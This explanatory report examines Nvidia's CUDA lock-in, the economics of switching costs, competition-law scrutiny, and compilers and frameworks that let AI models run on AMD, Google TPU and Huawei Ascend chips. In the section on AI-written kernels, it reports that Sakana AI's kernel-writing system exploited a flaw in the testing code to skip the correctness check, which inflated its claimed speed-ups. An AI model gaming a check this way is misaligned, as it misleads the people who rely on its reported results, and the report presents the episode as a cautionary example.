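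Meta released the framework PyTorch in 2017, and its developers tuned it for Nvidia chips from the start. Early users moved a model to the GPU with a command called "cuda", and AMD's version of PyTorch still uses that name so that existing programs will run. McMahon reports that PyTorch developers still test and tune new features on CUDA first, and that the standard installation sets PyTorch up for Nvidia GPUs. A Huawei engineer explained at a 2024 meeting that nobody automatically checks changes to PyTorch against chips supported outside its main code, so an update can break PyTorch on those chips.

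| Period | Addition to the platform | What someone leaving Nvidia has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | CUDA on gaming cards, free of charge | Kernels written in-house |
| From 2007 | Courses, a conference, forums and help from Nvidia's engineers | Staff skills and a place to find answers |
| From 2007, with cuDNN in 2014 | Tuned libraries | Kernels by Nvidia's specialists |
| After 2012 | Research code in CUDA | Kernels by other researchers |
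| From 2017 | PyTorch, tuned for CUDA first | Speed and reliability beneath the same model code |

PyTorch also made CUDA easier to leave for people who never write a kernel. They depend on CUDA only through the layers below their own code, which somebody else can in principle replace for all of them at once.

Years of use have also made the software trustworthy, which is harder to copy than a list of functions. Huang told Patel that when a program fails on CUDA, the fault is more likely in the developer's own code than in the "mountain of code underneath." On a less tested platform, the developer has to suspect both, which can turn an hour of debugging into days. A company comparing chip prices would have trouble estimating this extra time in advance.

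### Why OpenCL and ROCm fell behind

The most direct challenge to CUDA was OpenCL, a programming standard for chips from any maker. Apple proposed it, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published the first version in December 2008, two years after Nvidia announced CUDA. AMD, Intel and Nvidia itself supported it.

A common standard is easiest to agree on when it covers only what every chip can do, but this limit can make programs slower. Abraham and Okoli measured the effect with programs they wrote themselves, though they did not test OpenCL. One program adds up a long list of numbers, and they wrote it once with Nvidia's special instructions and once with only the basic operations that all makers' GPUs share. On the Nvidia T4, the portable version ran at 62.5% of the speed of the native one, mainly because it lacked an instruction that lets threads (parallel strands of a program)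 swap numbers directly instead of going through shared memory. On an Apple chip, leaving out that instruction slowed the program by only about 2%. For two other programs, matrix multiplication and counting, the portable versions were at least as fast as the native ones on both chips, though the matrix programs were far slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library.

Abraham and Okoli, citing earlier work, report that portable interfaces such as OpenCL usually reach 50 to 80% of native speed. At that speed, a buyer needs 1.25 to 2 times as many chips to do the same work. This hardly matters for a laptop program, but in a data centre the extra chips can cost more than a team of CUDA programmers.

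OpenCL also lacked a sponsor with Nvidia's incentives. A company that paid for a first-rate OpenCL library would have helped its rivals sell chips, whereas cuDNN helped sell only Nvidia's. Nvidia had little reason to keep its OpenCL support current and never adopted the main features of version 2.0, which Khronos released in 2013. Apple, which had started the project, deprecated OpenCL in 2018 in favour of its own Metal.

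AMD had the incentive to build a rival, but for years it didn't have the money. It made a loss every year from 2012 to 2016, just as deep learning was taking off. It launched ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2016. ROCm includes a programming interface called HIP that copies CUDA's functions under new names, so a tool can convert much CUDA code automatically. The converted code often runs, but not necessarily fast. For example, CUDA programmers often assume that threads run in groups of 32, as they do on Nvidia chips, while many AMD chips run them in groups of 64.

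AMD also did not reach students the way Nvidia had. For years it officially supported ROCm on only a few cards, mostly for data centres, and mainly on Linux. Ready-made PyTorch packages for AMD chips arrived in 2021, four years after PyTorch itself. At the end of 2024, SemiAnalysis still found that bugs made ordinary training on AMD's MI300X impossible without a good deal of help from AMD. In the same tests, according to McMahon, SemiAnalysis met no Nvidia-specific bugs on the H100 and H200 and barely needed the one engineer Nvidia had assigned to it. AMD has improved since, as its quick work on DeepSeek V4 suggests.

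Huawei is now trying to repeat Nvidia's early strategy with CANN. McMahon cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help rewrite their CUDA code. But in 2025, an intern who had spent six months working on Ascend chips called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" and wrote that solutions were hard to find online. When McMahon compared the two companies' developer forums, Nvidia's had several threads from the preceding days, while the latest posts on Huawei's were months old. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, and Bruegel reports that it has been recruiting universities and laboratories to contribute. Huawei's customers, unlike AMD's in 2016, cannot freely buy the leading product, so they have a reason to put up with the early faults.

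### Network effects and switching costs

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), analysed products that become more valuable as more people use them. The effect is direct for telephones, because each new subscriber is someone to call, and indirect for computers, because programmers write more software for a machine that many people own. CUDA works like a computer platform. A company benefits indirectly from its competitors' GPUs, through the kernels, bug reports and trained engineers that come with a large number of them. Katz and Shapiro also gave expectations a central role, since buyers choose a platform they expect to be widely used and thereby make it widely used.

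Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), worked out how an early lead can become permanent. Suppose a developer would prefer platform B to platform A by an amount g if both had the same number of users. Each additional user adds r to a platform's value. If A has n_A users and B has n_B, the developer chooses A anyway when:

r × (n_A − n_B) > g, or equivalently n_A − n_B > g/r

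If B's own advantage is worth $1,000 to a developer and each additional user adds one cent, the developer chooses A once it leads by more than 100,000 users. Arthur imagined developers with opposite tastes arriving in random order. The lead goes back and forth for a while, but chance eventually pushes it past the threshold, and from then on everyone chooses the leader. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David similarly argued from history that the QWERTY keyboard survived, although faster layouts existed, because typists had learned it and offices had bought machines to match.

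Arthur's basic model doesn't include a company that owns a platform and can spend money to make it win. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer cover that case in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of research on switching costs and network effects. A seller whose customers will find it hard to leave has reason to offer them a bargain early and charge more later. Free CUDA tools, years of losses and today's high margins fit this pattern, although Nvidia could hardly have foreseen in 2006 how much AI companies would pay for its chips.

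For a customer who already uses the platform, the highest premium that the seller can charge over a rival is:

premium = q + s

q is how much more the seller's product is worth to the customer than the rival's, and s is the customer's switching cost. If Nvidia's chips are worth $3 million more to a company than AMD's, and moving its code would cost $5 million, Nvidia can charge up to $8 million more before the company leaves. A new company with no CUDA code would pay at most $3 million more. The premium alone does not show how much of it comes from q and how much from s.

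### Better product or lock-in?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often stay with a worse product. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reviewed the evidence on keyboards and found little to show that the Dvorak layout was much better than QWERTY. They thought the best-known trial in its favour, a wartime US Navy study, was badly designed and possibly run by Dvorak himself. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than those given more practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that lock-in is a market failure only if people could have known about a better option at the time and switched to it for less than they would have gained. They found hardly any convincing cases.

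CUDA's history doesn't show a better technology losing to a worse one. OpenCL was slower to write and often slower to run, and ROCm arrived late and full of faults. Chance seems to have played a smaller part than in Arthur's model. AMD also had a large base of gaming cards in 2007, so the cards alone cannot explain why researchers settled on Nvidia. Unlike AMD, Nvidia spent heavily for years on software that few customers were asking for. Nvidia was also lucky that neural networks turned out to need the same arithmetic as the scientific programs for which it had built CUDA.

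The best evidence that lock-in protects Nvidia is that rival chips with stronger specifications have sold poorly. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's H100 has 80, yet the MI300X took only a small part of the market. Nvidia's defenders can reply that a chip with unreliable software is a worse product, whatever its memory. But CUDA is reliable partly because so many people use it and report its faults, so some of its quality is a network effect. A rival with an equally good chip could still offer a worse product for years.

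Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether the market had made a mistake. That question matters less for strategic dependence, because a customer can be exposed to a supplier's government even when it has bought the best product.

### Licences and competition authorities

Nvidia's licence terms add legal obstacles to the technical ones. The cuDNN licence lets developers use the library only in applications that run on Nvidia GPUs. In late 2017 Nvidia also changed the terms for its consumer graphics drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Researchers had developed deep learning on cheap gaming cards, and the change pushed companies that wanted to run it at large scale towards more expensive cards.

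A clause in the CUDA licence, online since 2021, forbids users to reverse engineer the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for another company's hardware. This output includes PTX, a kind of generic machine code that Nvidia's driver turns into instructions for a particular GPU. Several programmers have built tools that translate PTX into instructions for AMD chips, so that someone can run a CUDA program on those chips without having its source code.

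Under the clause, a company can still convert its own source code with HIP, write new kernels or run a PyTorch model on another chip. The clause matters most for commercial programs that customers receive only in compiled form, which are common in engineering and science but less so in AI, where much of the software is open source. It may also be hard to enforce in the European Union, whose software directive lets lawful users decompile a program when they have no other way to make independently written software work with it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. Whether translating CUDA output for another chip would meet that condition is uncertain.

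In June 2024, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in an opinion on generative AI that CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips and is the sector's most used software environment. One respondent to its consultation called the use of ROCm "very marginal" and expected the maturity and size of such ecosystems to produce inertia. The authority concluded that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train large models. It also reported companies' concerns about dependence on CUDA, supply restrictions and unfair contract terms.

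None of this is a finding that Nvidia broke the law. European Union law allows a company to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it. The authority also wrote that such opinions are meant to explain how a sector works, not to rule on companies' conduct. A separate investigation, in which French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, could lead to a ruling. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the head of investigations said in July 2026 that the probe was nearing its end, but set no date for a decision.

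Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the site from which people download most open-weight models, for almost $13 billion. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*, citing Reuters, reported that the US Justice Department had asked how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own both the site where many users first choose a model and the software that most of them run it on. It could, for example, show Nvidia-ready versions of a model more prominently than others.

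### Developers, market share and margins

In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia counted 5.9 million developers who used CUDA and its other software tools. The number is a poor measure of switching costs, because it includes both people who have written kernels for ten years and people who once downloaded a tool. The other side of the network is the GPUs in use, which Huang put at several hundred million in the interview with Patel. Most of those are not data-centre chips, but developers can learn and test on them.

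Nvidia supplies roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity, according to Bruegel, which used estimates by the research group Epoch AI. If both figures are right, the average Nvidia chip has about twice the capacity of the average rival chip. Part of Nvidia's lead therefore comes from hardware, although the comparison includes older and cheaper chips that rivals designed for lighter work.

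In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the gross margin as 74.8%, which means that Nvidia had direct costs of about $25 for every $100 of sales. The margin was 75.0% in each of the two previous quarters, by Nvidia's own adjusted figures.

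Patel argued from Nvidia's margin that a rival chip doesn't have to match Nvidia's. At a 70% margin, a company that could make its own chips at the same cost would pay $30 for what Nvidia sells for $100, so it would break even with a chip only 30% as fast, if electricity and buildings cost nothing. Huang replied that companies that help others design chips also earn margins of about 65%. At that margin, the same chip would cost the buyer about $86 and would have to be at least 86% as fast to break even. A buyer's savings therefore depend heavily on how much of the design work it can do itself.

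Patel pointed out that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five very large cloud companies, which can afford to write their own kernels. Huang answered that most of the chips in those clouds serve outside customers. These customers bring CUDA code and rent chips that run it, so a cloud company may still need Nvidia's chips even if it has the skill to leave CUDA.

Nvidia's market share also depends on supply, which has little to do with software. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Huang told Patel that suppliers expand their factories for Nvidia because they know it can sell what they produce. A rival with equally good chips and software might still fail to get enough memory or advanced packaging, the process that joins chips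 and memory into one unit. While demand exceeds supply, as Huang said it did in April, market shares partly depend on how many chips each company can get made.

Nvidia's share and margins thus result from better chips, secured supply and the difficulty of leaving CUDA. Looking at buyers who can leave easily helps separate the last of these from the other two. If they also stay with Nvidia, the chips or the supply are probably the reason. If they leave while others stay, the difficulty of switching is the more likely reason the others stay. How easy leaving can become depends first on the compilers and frameworks that let the same program run on more than one company's chips.

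## What compilers and frameworks can make portable

Changing the device name in a PyTorch script, as Basile and colleagues propose for TPUs, is often enough to get correct results on another company's chip. Getting them at a competitive speed takes more work, mostly in the software between the script and the hardware.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

A PyTorch model can pass through five steps on its way to an accelerator:

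1. PyTorch's dispatcher looks up the code registered for each operation on the chosen chip.
2. A plug-in from the chipmaker supplies that code and the means to reserve memory and copy data.
3. A capture tool records many operations together as one graph.
4. A compiler turns the graph into new kernels that combine several operations.
5. Engineers write kernels by hand for the slowest parts.

Nvidia does not need a plug-in because its code is part of PyTorch. Google and Huawei attach their plug-ins through PrivateUse1, PyTorch's entry point for new accelerators. Once a plug-in covers the operations a model uses, the model runs correctly, which is functional portability. The model may still be slow if the chip runs one operation at a time. Google's plug-in, TorchTPU, has a debugging mode that stops after every operation so that a developer can find where a wrong number first appears.

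The third and fourth steps start when a developer calls torch.compile. A component called TorchDynamo follows the Python program and records its operations in a graph. If the program does something TorchDynamo cannot record, such as choosing the next operation based on a value it has just computed, TorchDynamo ends the graph there and starts another. A compiler can only combine operations within one graph, so programs split into many graphs gain little.

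On Nvidia chips, the graph normally goes to TorchInductor, which writes kernels mostly in Triton, a Python-like language that OpenAI developed. On TPUs, according to Basile and colleagues, TorchTPU translates the graph into StableHLO, a standard format for matrix operations, and passes it to Google's compiler XLA. They chose XLA partly because it can overlap arithmetic with communication between chips. Changes in input size, such as a prompt of a new length, can force XLA to compile again, and Google's engineers were still working on this in April 2026.

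A compiler picks from the rearrangements its developers built into it. For an unusual design, such as experts spread over hundreds of chips, a good programmer can often find a better arrangement, and doing so is the fifth step. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes this work for Qwen3.5 397B, the first large open-weight model that Google's engineers tuned for TorchTPU. The tuning took hundreds of engineering hours.

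One change was to the messages that tell each chip which experts should process which tokens. The original code sent the experts' identifiers and their weightings separately. Google's engineers merged the two transfers and saved about 80 microseconds per layer in a test on DeepSeek-V3. The model has 58 layers that need this transfer, so the change saves about 4.6 milliseconds for each pass through the model. A service that produces 100 tokens per second for a user, one at a time, has 10 milliseconds for each token, so the saving is almost half of the available time.

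The engineers also moved the step that adds up the experts' results from the TPU's main matrix cores to its SparseCores, which are better at moving data, and overlapped the step's stages. Throughput rose by 4 to 14% in tests with long prompts. Small transfers became slower when moved this way, so the code now checks the size first. The PyTorch program contains none of this knowledge, most of which is useless on an Nvidia chip.

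A few kernels account for most of a large model's computation, which makes it easier to change chips. *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), attributes more than 90% of the computation to matrix multiplication and a handful of attention kernels. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on a perfectly tuned chip, 90 of them in these kernels. If a new plug-in runs the kernels at a quarter of their possible speed, the job takes 90 × 4 + 10 = 370 seconds. If engineers tune only these kernels and leave everything else at a quarter speed, it takes 90 + 10 × 4 = 130 seconds. Performance portability therefore takes much less work than rewriting the whole platform, but engineers have to repeat that work for each new type of chip and often for each new model design.

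### Routes off CUDA

Companies have tried to replace CUDA at almost every level of this path. The table shows what a developer supplies on each route, what they get back, and where the route tends to fail.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLA and StableHLO | A graph from JAX or PyTorch | Programs for TPUs, GPUs or Trainium | New input sizes force recompilation; unusual operations need hand-written kernels |
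| MLIR | Whatever formats a compiler's authors choose to accept | Code for a chipmaker's final compiler | The last stages differ for every chip |
| ONNX | A trained model, exported from its framework | A file that an engine on another chip can run | Some PyTorch operations do not export; custom ones need new kernels |
| Triton | A kernel that describes work on blocks of data | Code for Nvidia or AMD chips, and for others with added compilers | Speed depends on the compiler's choices, and support is weaker outside Nvidia |
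| TileLang | A kernel that also sets out memory use and timing | Code in each chip's own language, such as CUDA C or Ascend C | A kernel that suits one chip's memory may need rewriting for another |
| TorchTPU | A PyTorch program | StableHLO, then TPU code from XLA | Correct but slow where no TPU kernel exists |
| torch_npu | A PyTorch program | Calls to kernels in CANN | PyTorch updates can break it; some matrix sizes lack a fast kernel |
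| ZLUDA | A compiled CUDA program | Code for AMD chips | Missing CUDA functions and Nvidia's closed libraries |
| SCALE | The source code of a CUDA program | A program for AMD chips | Missing library functions; no help without the source code |

XLA is the most portable of the compilers in practice. PyTorch's notes on an earlier adapter list TPUs, GPUs and Amazon's chips among its targets. But XLA needs detailed information about each chip, and its best-tested target is Google's own TPU.

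MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers, so two companies can both use it and still produce incompatible kernels. Huawei's Ascend compiler is an example. *HIVM* (Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by Huawei engineers, follows a single kernel through the compiler's layers, the lowest of which describe only Ascend hardware. AscendNPU IR's *IR Interface Overview* lists options, both off by default, for feeding the compiler PyTorch graphs or Triton kernels. With these options, kernels that developers wrote with Nvidia in mind could at least be compiled for an Ascend chip, although the manual gives no speeds.

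ONNX is a file format for whole models. McMahon compares it to the PDF because a developer can export a model from one framework and run it with other software on another chip. Huawei maintains its own version of the engine that runs ONNX files, so a company could train a model on Nvidia chips and deploy it on Ascend. The files describe a model's operations, but how fast those operations run depends on the kernels for the new chip.

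ZLUDA and SCALE let existing CUDA programs run on AMD chips. ZLUDA, which Andrzej Janik began as a project for Intel's graphics chips, replaces Nvidia's driver library and translates a program's compiled kernels. AMD paid for the work for two years, stopped in 2024 and then asked Janik to withdraw the code he had published. He restarted the project with another backer. SCALE, from the British start-up Spectral Compute, compiles CUDA source code directly for AMD chips, so developers don't need a separate HIP version. Neither tool can automatically translate the algorithms in Nvidia's closed libraries, so both redirect those calls to AMD's libraries, where speed depends on AMD's kernels. Nvidia's licence terms add a legal risk for ZLUDA's approach.

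Neither tool matters much to someone who runs a language model in PyTorch, and neither supports Ascend chips or TPUs. Their cores work very differently from the hardware CUDA programs are written for, which runs many parallel threads.

### Google's third attempt and Huawei's plug-in

TorchTPU is at least the third way of running vLLM on TPUs. The first prototype used an adapter called PyTorch/XLA, which collected operations, compiled them later, and required every chip to run the same program. PyTorch scripts often break that rule in small ways, such as having one chip's process also write the log, and developers had to find and remove these differences. The second version used a layer called TorchAX to translate PyTorch operations into Google's own framework, JAX. This gave access to mature TPU kernels but caused many new problems. TorchTPU makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device and keeps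 XLA and the TPU kernels underneath, so most kernels from the second version should carry over with small changes.

TorchTPU was still in private beta in early September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues expected Google to publish the code around the PyTorch Conference in mid-October, and Google planned to tune other open-weight models after Qwen, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In their first tests, TPUs often served Qwen more cheaply than Nvidia's Blackwell chips did. But vLLM and its main rival SGLang still focused their day-0 support (making a new model usable on the day of its release) on Nvidia, with what Ibarra and colleagues call passable coverage for AMD. Google has known how to run models well on TPUs for a decade but took until 2026 to get near the same result for outsiders, which suggests that much of the work of making models portable is in the software customers use.

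Huawei's torch_npu plays the same role as TorchTPU but has less backing. McMahon (2025) quotes developers who complained of version conflicts and patchy support for third-party extensions. Yu found that Ascend lacked a compiler that makes new kernels on demand, and Huawei has since started to fill that gap. A recipe on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, connects PyTorch's TorchInductor to a Huawei tool that fuses operations, and uses both for a DeepSeek model on an Ascend server. When it was written, the recipe needed a nightly, pre-release build of CANN.

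### CANN and the release of 30 September

All of these Ascend tools ultimately call CANN. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* divide it into a toolkit, a package of operators (ready-made kernels for common operations) and an acceleration package. Users can install and upgrade the parts of these packages separately, so they don't have to replace the whole platform when a new model needs one new kernel.

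Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's code. The next month Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Huawei would open most of the software by the end of the year, but only the interfaces of the compiler and of the virtual instruction set, the generic instructions that the compiler accepts. Outsiders could thus write tools that generate Ascend code but could not change the last stage of translation. The plan still went further than Nvidia has with CUDA, whose main libraries remain closed.

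The most important outside contribution came from DeepSeek. On 30 September 2026 it published Ascend support for six of its kernel tools. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, each matches a component that DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips:

- TileLang, the language in which DeepSeek writes most of its kernels
- DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication
- DeepEP, for traffic between chips that hold different experts
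- FlashMLA, for sparse attention, which speeds up work on long texts
- TileKernels, for ordinary vector calculations and memory access
- DeepSelect, for picking out the entries that matter from a large set

Outsiders with Ascend chips could now download much of what they had lacked when V4 came out in April. DeepSeek said the tools came close to the hardware's limit in several important tests. It also thanked Huawei for its unreserved help and said the two companies were jointly developing a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips.

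According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), by Shan and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the release follows from what each company lacks. Huawei has chips and low-level software but no leading AI laboratory to prove them on. DeepSeek has demanding models and good kernel engineers but cannot buy the Nvidia chips it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's platform by 2028, perhaps by 2027, and they already call the platform mature. Their verdict is much more favourable than Yu's twelve repairs would suggest, but Yu used Huawei's public plug-in on the older Ascend 910, while Shan and Patel looked at the newer 950 and at code by engineers who know the model from the inside. An ordinary customer's experience is probably somewhere in between.

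### What TileLang shares and what it doesn't

A team at Peking University started TileLang, and DeepSeek adopted it for production. Its basic unit is the tile, a block of a matrix small enough to fit in a chip's fast memory. The programmer writes Python that sets the size of the tiles, which memory holds them and how much loading the next tile overlaps with computing the current one. The compiler handles the rest, including when parallel threads have to wait for one another. In an example from 雷峰网, a matrix multiplication takes more than 500 lines in CUDA and just over 30 in TileLang.

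In TileLang, different chips share the programming language, much of the kernel analysis, and the code that compiles and launches kernels. The rest is specific to each type of chip, with a separate target module choosing the instructions, the optimisations and the host code that starts the kernel. TileLang builds on Apache TVM, an older open-source compiler whose documentation lists a different code generator for each kind of processor. The Nvidia generator produces CUDA C, which Nvidia's own tools then compile, so TileLang still relies on CUDA for Nvidia chips even though programmers don't see it.

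The difference also appears in the code that programmers write. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration*, Huawei's guide to an earlier Ascend version, prints a complete kernel that adds two lists of 4,096 numbers. The kernel copies both lists from the chip's main memory to fast memory, adds them and copies the sum back. Its copy command is the same one that TileLang uses elsewhere. But it reserves space with a command for the "unified buffer," an Ascend memory, and adds the lists with an Ascend-only instruction, so a developer would have to edit the file to run it on an Nvidia chip. The September version may need fewer such commands, since it wraps Huawei's low-level language, Ascend C.

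Even chips with the same name can need different settings. Shan and Patel ran a small memory-reading test on an Ascend 950PR, dividing it into more and more parallel pieces. A read took 182 nanoseconds with 56 pieces and 391 with 64, probably because this chip has 56 vector cores and the last eight pieces had to wait for a second round. Huawei sells versions of the 950PR with different numbers of cores because many chips have manufacturing defects. A kernel with a fixed number of pieces will waste time on some of these versions.

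One language and one set of skills can therefore serve several chips, but 雷峰网's headline promise that one set of code can run on every chip is too strong. TileLang's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists an attention kernel that matches DeepSeek's hand-tuned FlashMLA on Nvidia's H100 in about 80 lines, and another that matches AMD's hand-written assembly code on the MI300X. The two kernels are separate files, and both performance claims come from TileLang's own developers. Shan and Patel also link to separate new Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and DeepEP, the libraries closest to the hardware, while the other four tools keep one repository for both suppliers.

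DeepSeek's release also makes it harder to tie V4's users to Huawei. DeepSeek wanted an alternative to Nvidia, but a company with kernels for both platforms can switch between them in either direction. Only code it writes for Ascend alone, like the addition kernel in Huawei's guide, would tie it to Huawei.

### Kernels that AI systems write

Much of the cost of changing chips is the time of scarce kernel engineers. AI systems can now do part of this work, and most of the evidence on how much they can do comes from Nvidia chips.

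The usual test of how well models write kernels is KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 250 PyTorch programs, from single operations to whole networks, and for each one a model has to write a kernel that gives the same results faster. At the time, the best models beat PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. *CUDA Agent* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported a model that beat torch.compile on all the tasks at the two easier levels and on 92% of those at the hardest level. The researchers trained it by letting it write, run and time a large number of kernels.

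Results for other chips are rarer. Meta's December 2025 paper *KernelEvolve* describes a system that writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Meta's own accelerators. The system produced correct kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of three platforms, and Meta says it cut development time from weeks to hours. Gimlet Labs, a start-up, found in 2025 that AI-written kernels ran PyTorch modules on Apple's chips 1.87 times as fast on average as the existing code.

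Ascend is a harder case because models have far less public code to learn from. In *AscendKernelGen* (2026), none of the baseline model's attempts at the benchmark's more complex kernels compiled. The researchers then trained a model on worked examples of how experts reason about real Ascend kernels. With that training, at least one of ten attempts compiled for 95.5% of the tasks, and 64% of the results were functionally correct. More than a third of the tasks therefore still lacked a working kernel, and a correct kernel may be slow. Newer general-purpose models probably do better. The baseline's failure shows that CUDA's large base of public code also protects Nvidia because AI systems learned CUDA from it. The improvement after training shows that a supplier can overcome this disadvantage fairly quickly if it prepares its own training material.

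Some reported speed-ups have been wrong. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced in February 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" made programs 10 to 100 times faster, a claim that McMahon repeats. Within days, outside programmers found that one kernel, advertised as about 150 times faster, was three times slower than the original. Sakana admitted that its system had found a memory flaw in the testing code that let kernels skip the check for correct answers. Kernels could also pass some KernelBench tasks without doing the calculation, because the correct outputs were very close to zero or very uniform, so the research organisation METR left those tasks out.

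Beating torch.compile doesn't show that AI-written kernels can match the ones a cloud company would miss if it left Nvidia, because torch.compile is a general-purpose compiler and specialists tuned those kernels by hand. Most of these tests also use a single chip, so they leave out the traffic between chips that took up so much of Google's effort on TPUs. AI has already made it much cheaper to write kernels for the many ordinary operations a new chip must support. It is less clear from the published tests how much AI lowers the cost of the hardest kernels.

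### Who runs the neutral layers

Because PyTorch sits above every chip, a supplier that controlled it could do a lot of damage to its rivals, but no supplier controls it. The PyTorch Foundation admitted Huawei as a premier member in October 2023, and according to McMahon the existing premier members, including Nvidia, approved this unanimously. Huawei received a seat on the governing board, but individual maintainers decide what code goes into PyTorch, and Huawei's torch_npu remains outside.

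An open project can favour one company even if nobody on its board intends it. PyTorch does so when its developers test changes on Nvidia chips first. Any supplier can pay to reduce this disadvantage. IBM, which makes an accelerator called Spyre, planned in the first half of 2026 to contribute common tests to PyTorch and to set up automatic checks for hardware code kept outside it. Such tests would also help Huawei and other companies in its position.

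Which chips developers support first also depends on money. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang have founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk respectively, and SemiAnalysis reports that each has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Both are now working with Google on TorchTPU. Their code is open, but a chipmaker without such partners will wait longer for a version that runs on its chips. For a buyer who wants to run new models on the day they are released, that delay can matter more than the open licence.

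TileLang may face a similar pull. Its Nvidia version has the most complete set of features, and AMD, Apple and Ascend 950 chips have official support. But The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek, TileLang's most important user, is helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips. If those chips gain features that suit DeepSeek's kernels, the Ascend version of TileLang could become better than the others with no change in its licence. AMD or Nvidia could improve their own versions, since the source code is open, but they cannot so easily match Huawei's advantage of knowing a year or more in advance what the next DeepSeek model will need.

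## How fast one model runs on different chips

In 2023, a researcher who moved PyTorch code from an Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU could expect much of it to fail or run very slowly. For *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested a little over 60 functions from each of PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow (an older Google framework), made up of the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They ran each function's official test on an Nvidia T4 and a third-generation TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, against 8% on the GPU. The 20 most used functions did no better than the others. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that the team could time on both chips, 35 (81.4%) ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. The sorting test took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU.

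The TPU itself was not the main cause. Only 3% of the JAX functions failed on it, and 92% of those the team timed ran faster there than on the T4, because Google had developed JAX with TPUs in mind. The most extreme PyTorch delays probably came from Google's compiler, XLA, which has to compile an operation before its first run. Compiling can take far longer than the calculation in a tiny test, but matters less in a long job that runs the compiled operation many times.

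Google has since replaced its PyTorch adapter twice, most recently with TorchTPU. The typical workload has also changed, as many companies now run a few well-known language models through inference engines such as vLLM. Those models spend most of their time in a handful of kernels. Mince and colleagues deliberately tested single functions because popular programs would have hidden the problems that unusual research ideas run into. Their result may still hold for a researcher with an unusual design, but a company that wants to serve a popular model needs measurements of that model.

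### DeepSeek V4 from day 0 to day 43

Shan and colleagues kept the most detailed public record of one model's speed on different chips, tracking DeepSeek V4-Pro from its release in April 2026 to early June. They used InferenceX, an open-source benchmark from their firm, SemiAnalysis. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe it as running continuously on hundreds of chips. For each chip, the team tests the set-ups that engineers have published, even those that work badly, by sending the model requests from more and more users at once. A typical request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

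The result for each chip is a curve that runs from serving few users quickly to serving many users slowly but producing more tokens in total. The trade-off exists because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis calls the speed each user sees "interactivity" and the total per chip "throughput." A claim that one chip is twice as fast as another therefore needs to include the point on the curve where they were compared.

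On Nvidia's chips, vLLM and SGLang ran V4-Pro as soon as DeepSeek released it. Most set-ups for the B200 and B300, the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, worked without major problems. For the GB200 rack, vLLM and Nvidia quickly supplied a set-up that runs prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) on separate chips. When many users shared the system, it delivered up to five times the throughput of a B200. Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, did much worse. A fault in how it handled V4-Pro's longer token vectors corrupted the output for more than a week, and Shan's team did not trace the cause until day 9. Nvidia's strong start therefore came from vLLM and SGLang, two open projects whose developers write for CUDA first.

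AMD's MI355X also ran V4-Pro on day 0, but at only one or two tokens per second per user, well below reading speed. It could run only an FP8 version of the model, and AMD's own engine, ATOM, could serve only one user at a time. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, the launch announcement from SGLang's developers, listed AMD among the supported hardware. The listing was correct in that the model ran, but a buyer who relied on it would have had an unusable service. By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised throughput on the same chip more than a hundredfold.

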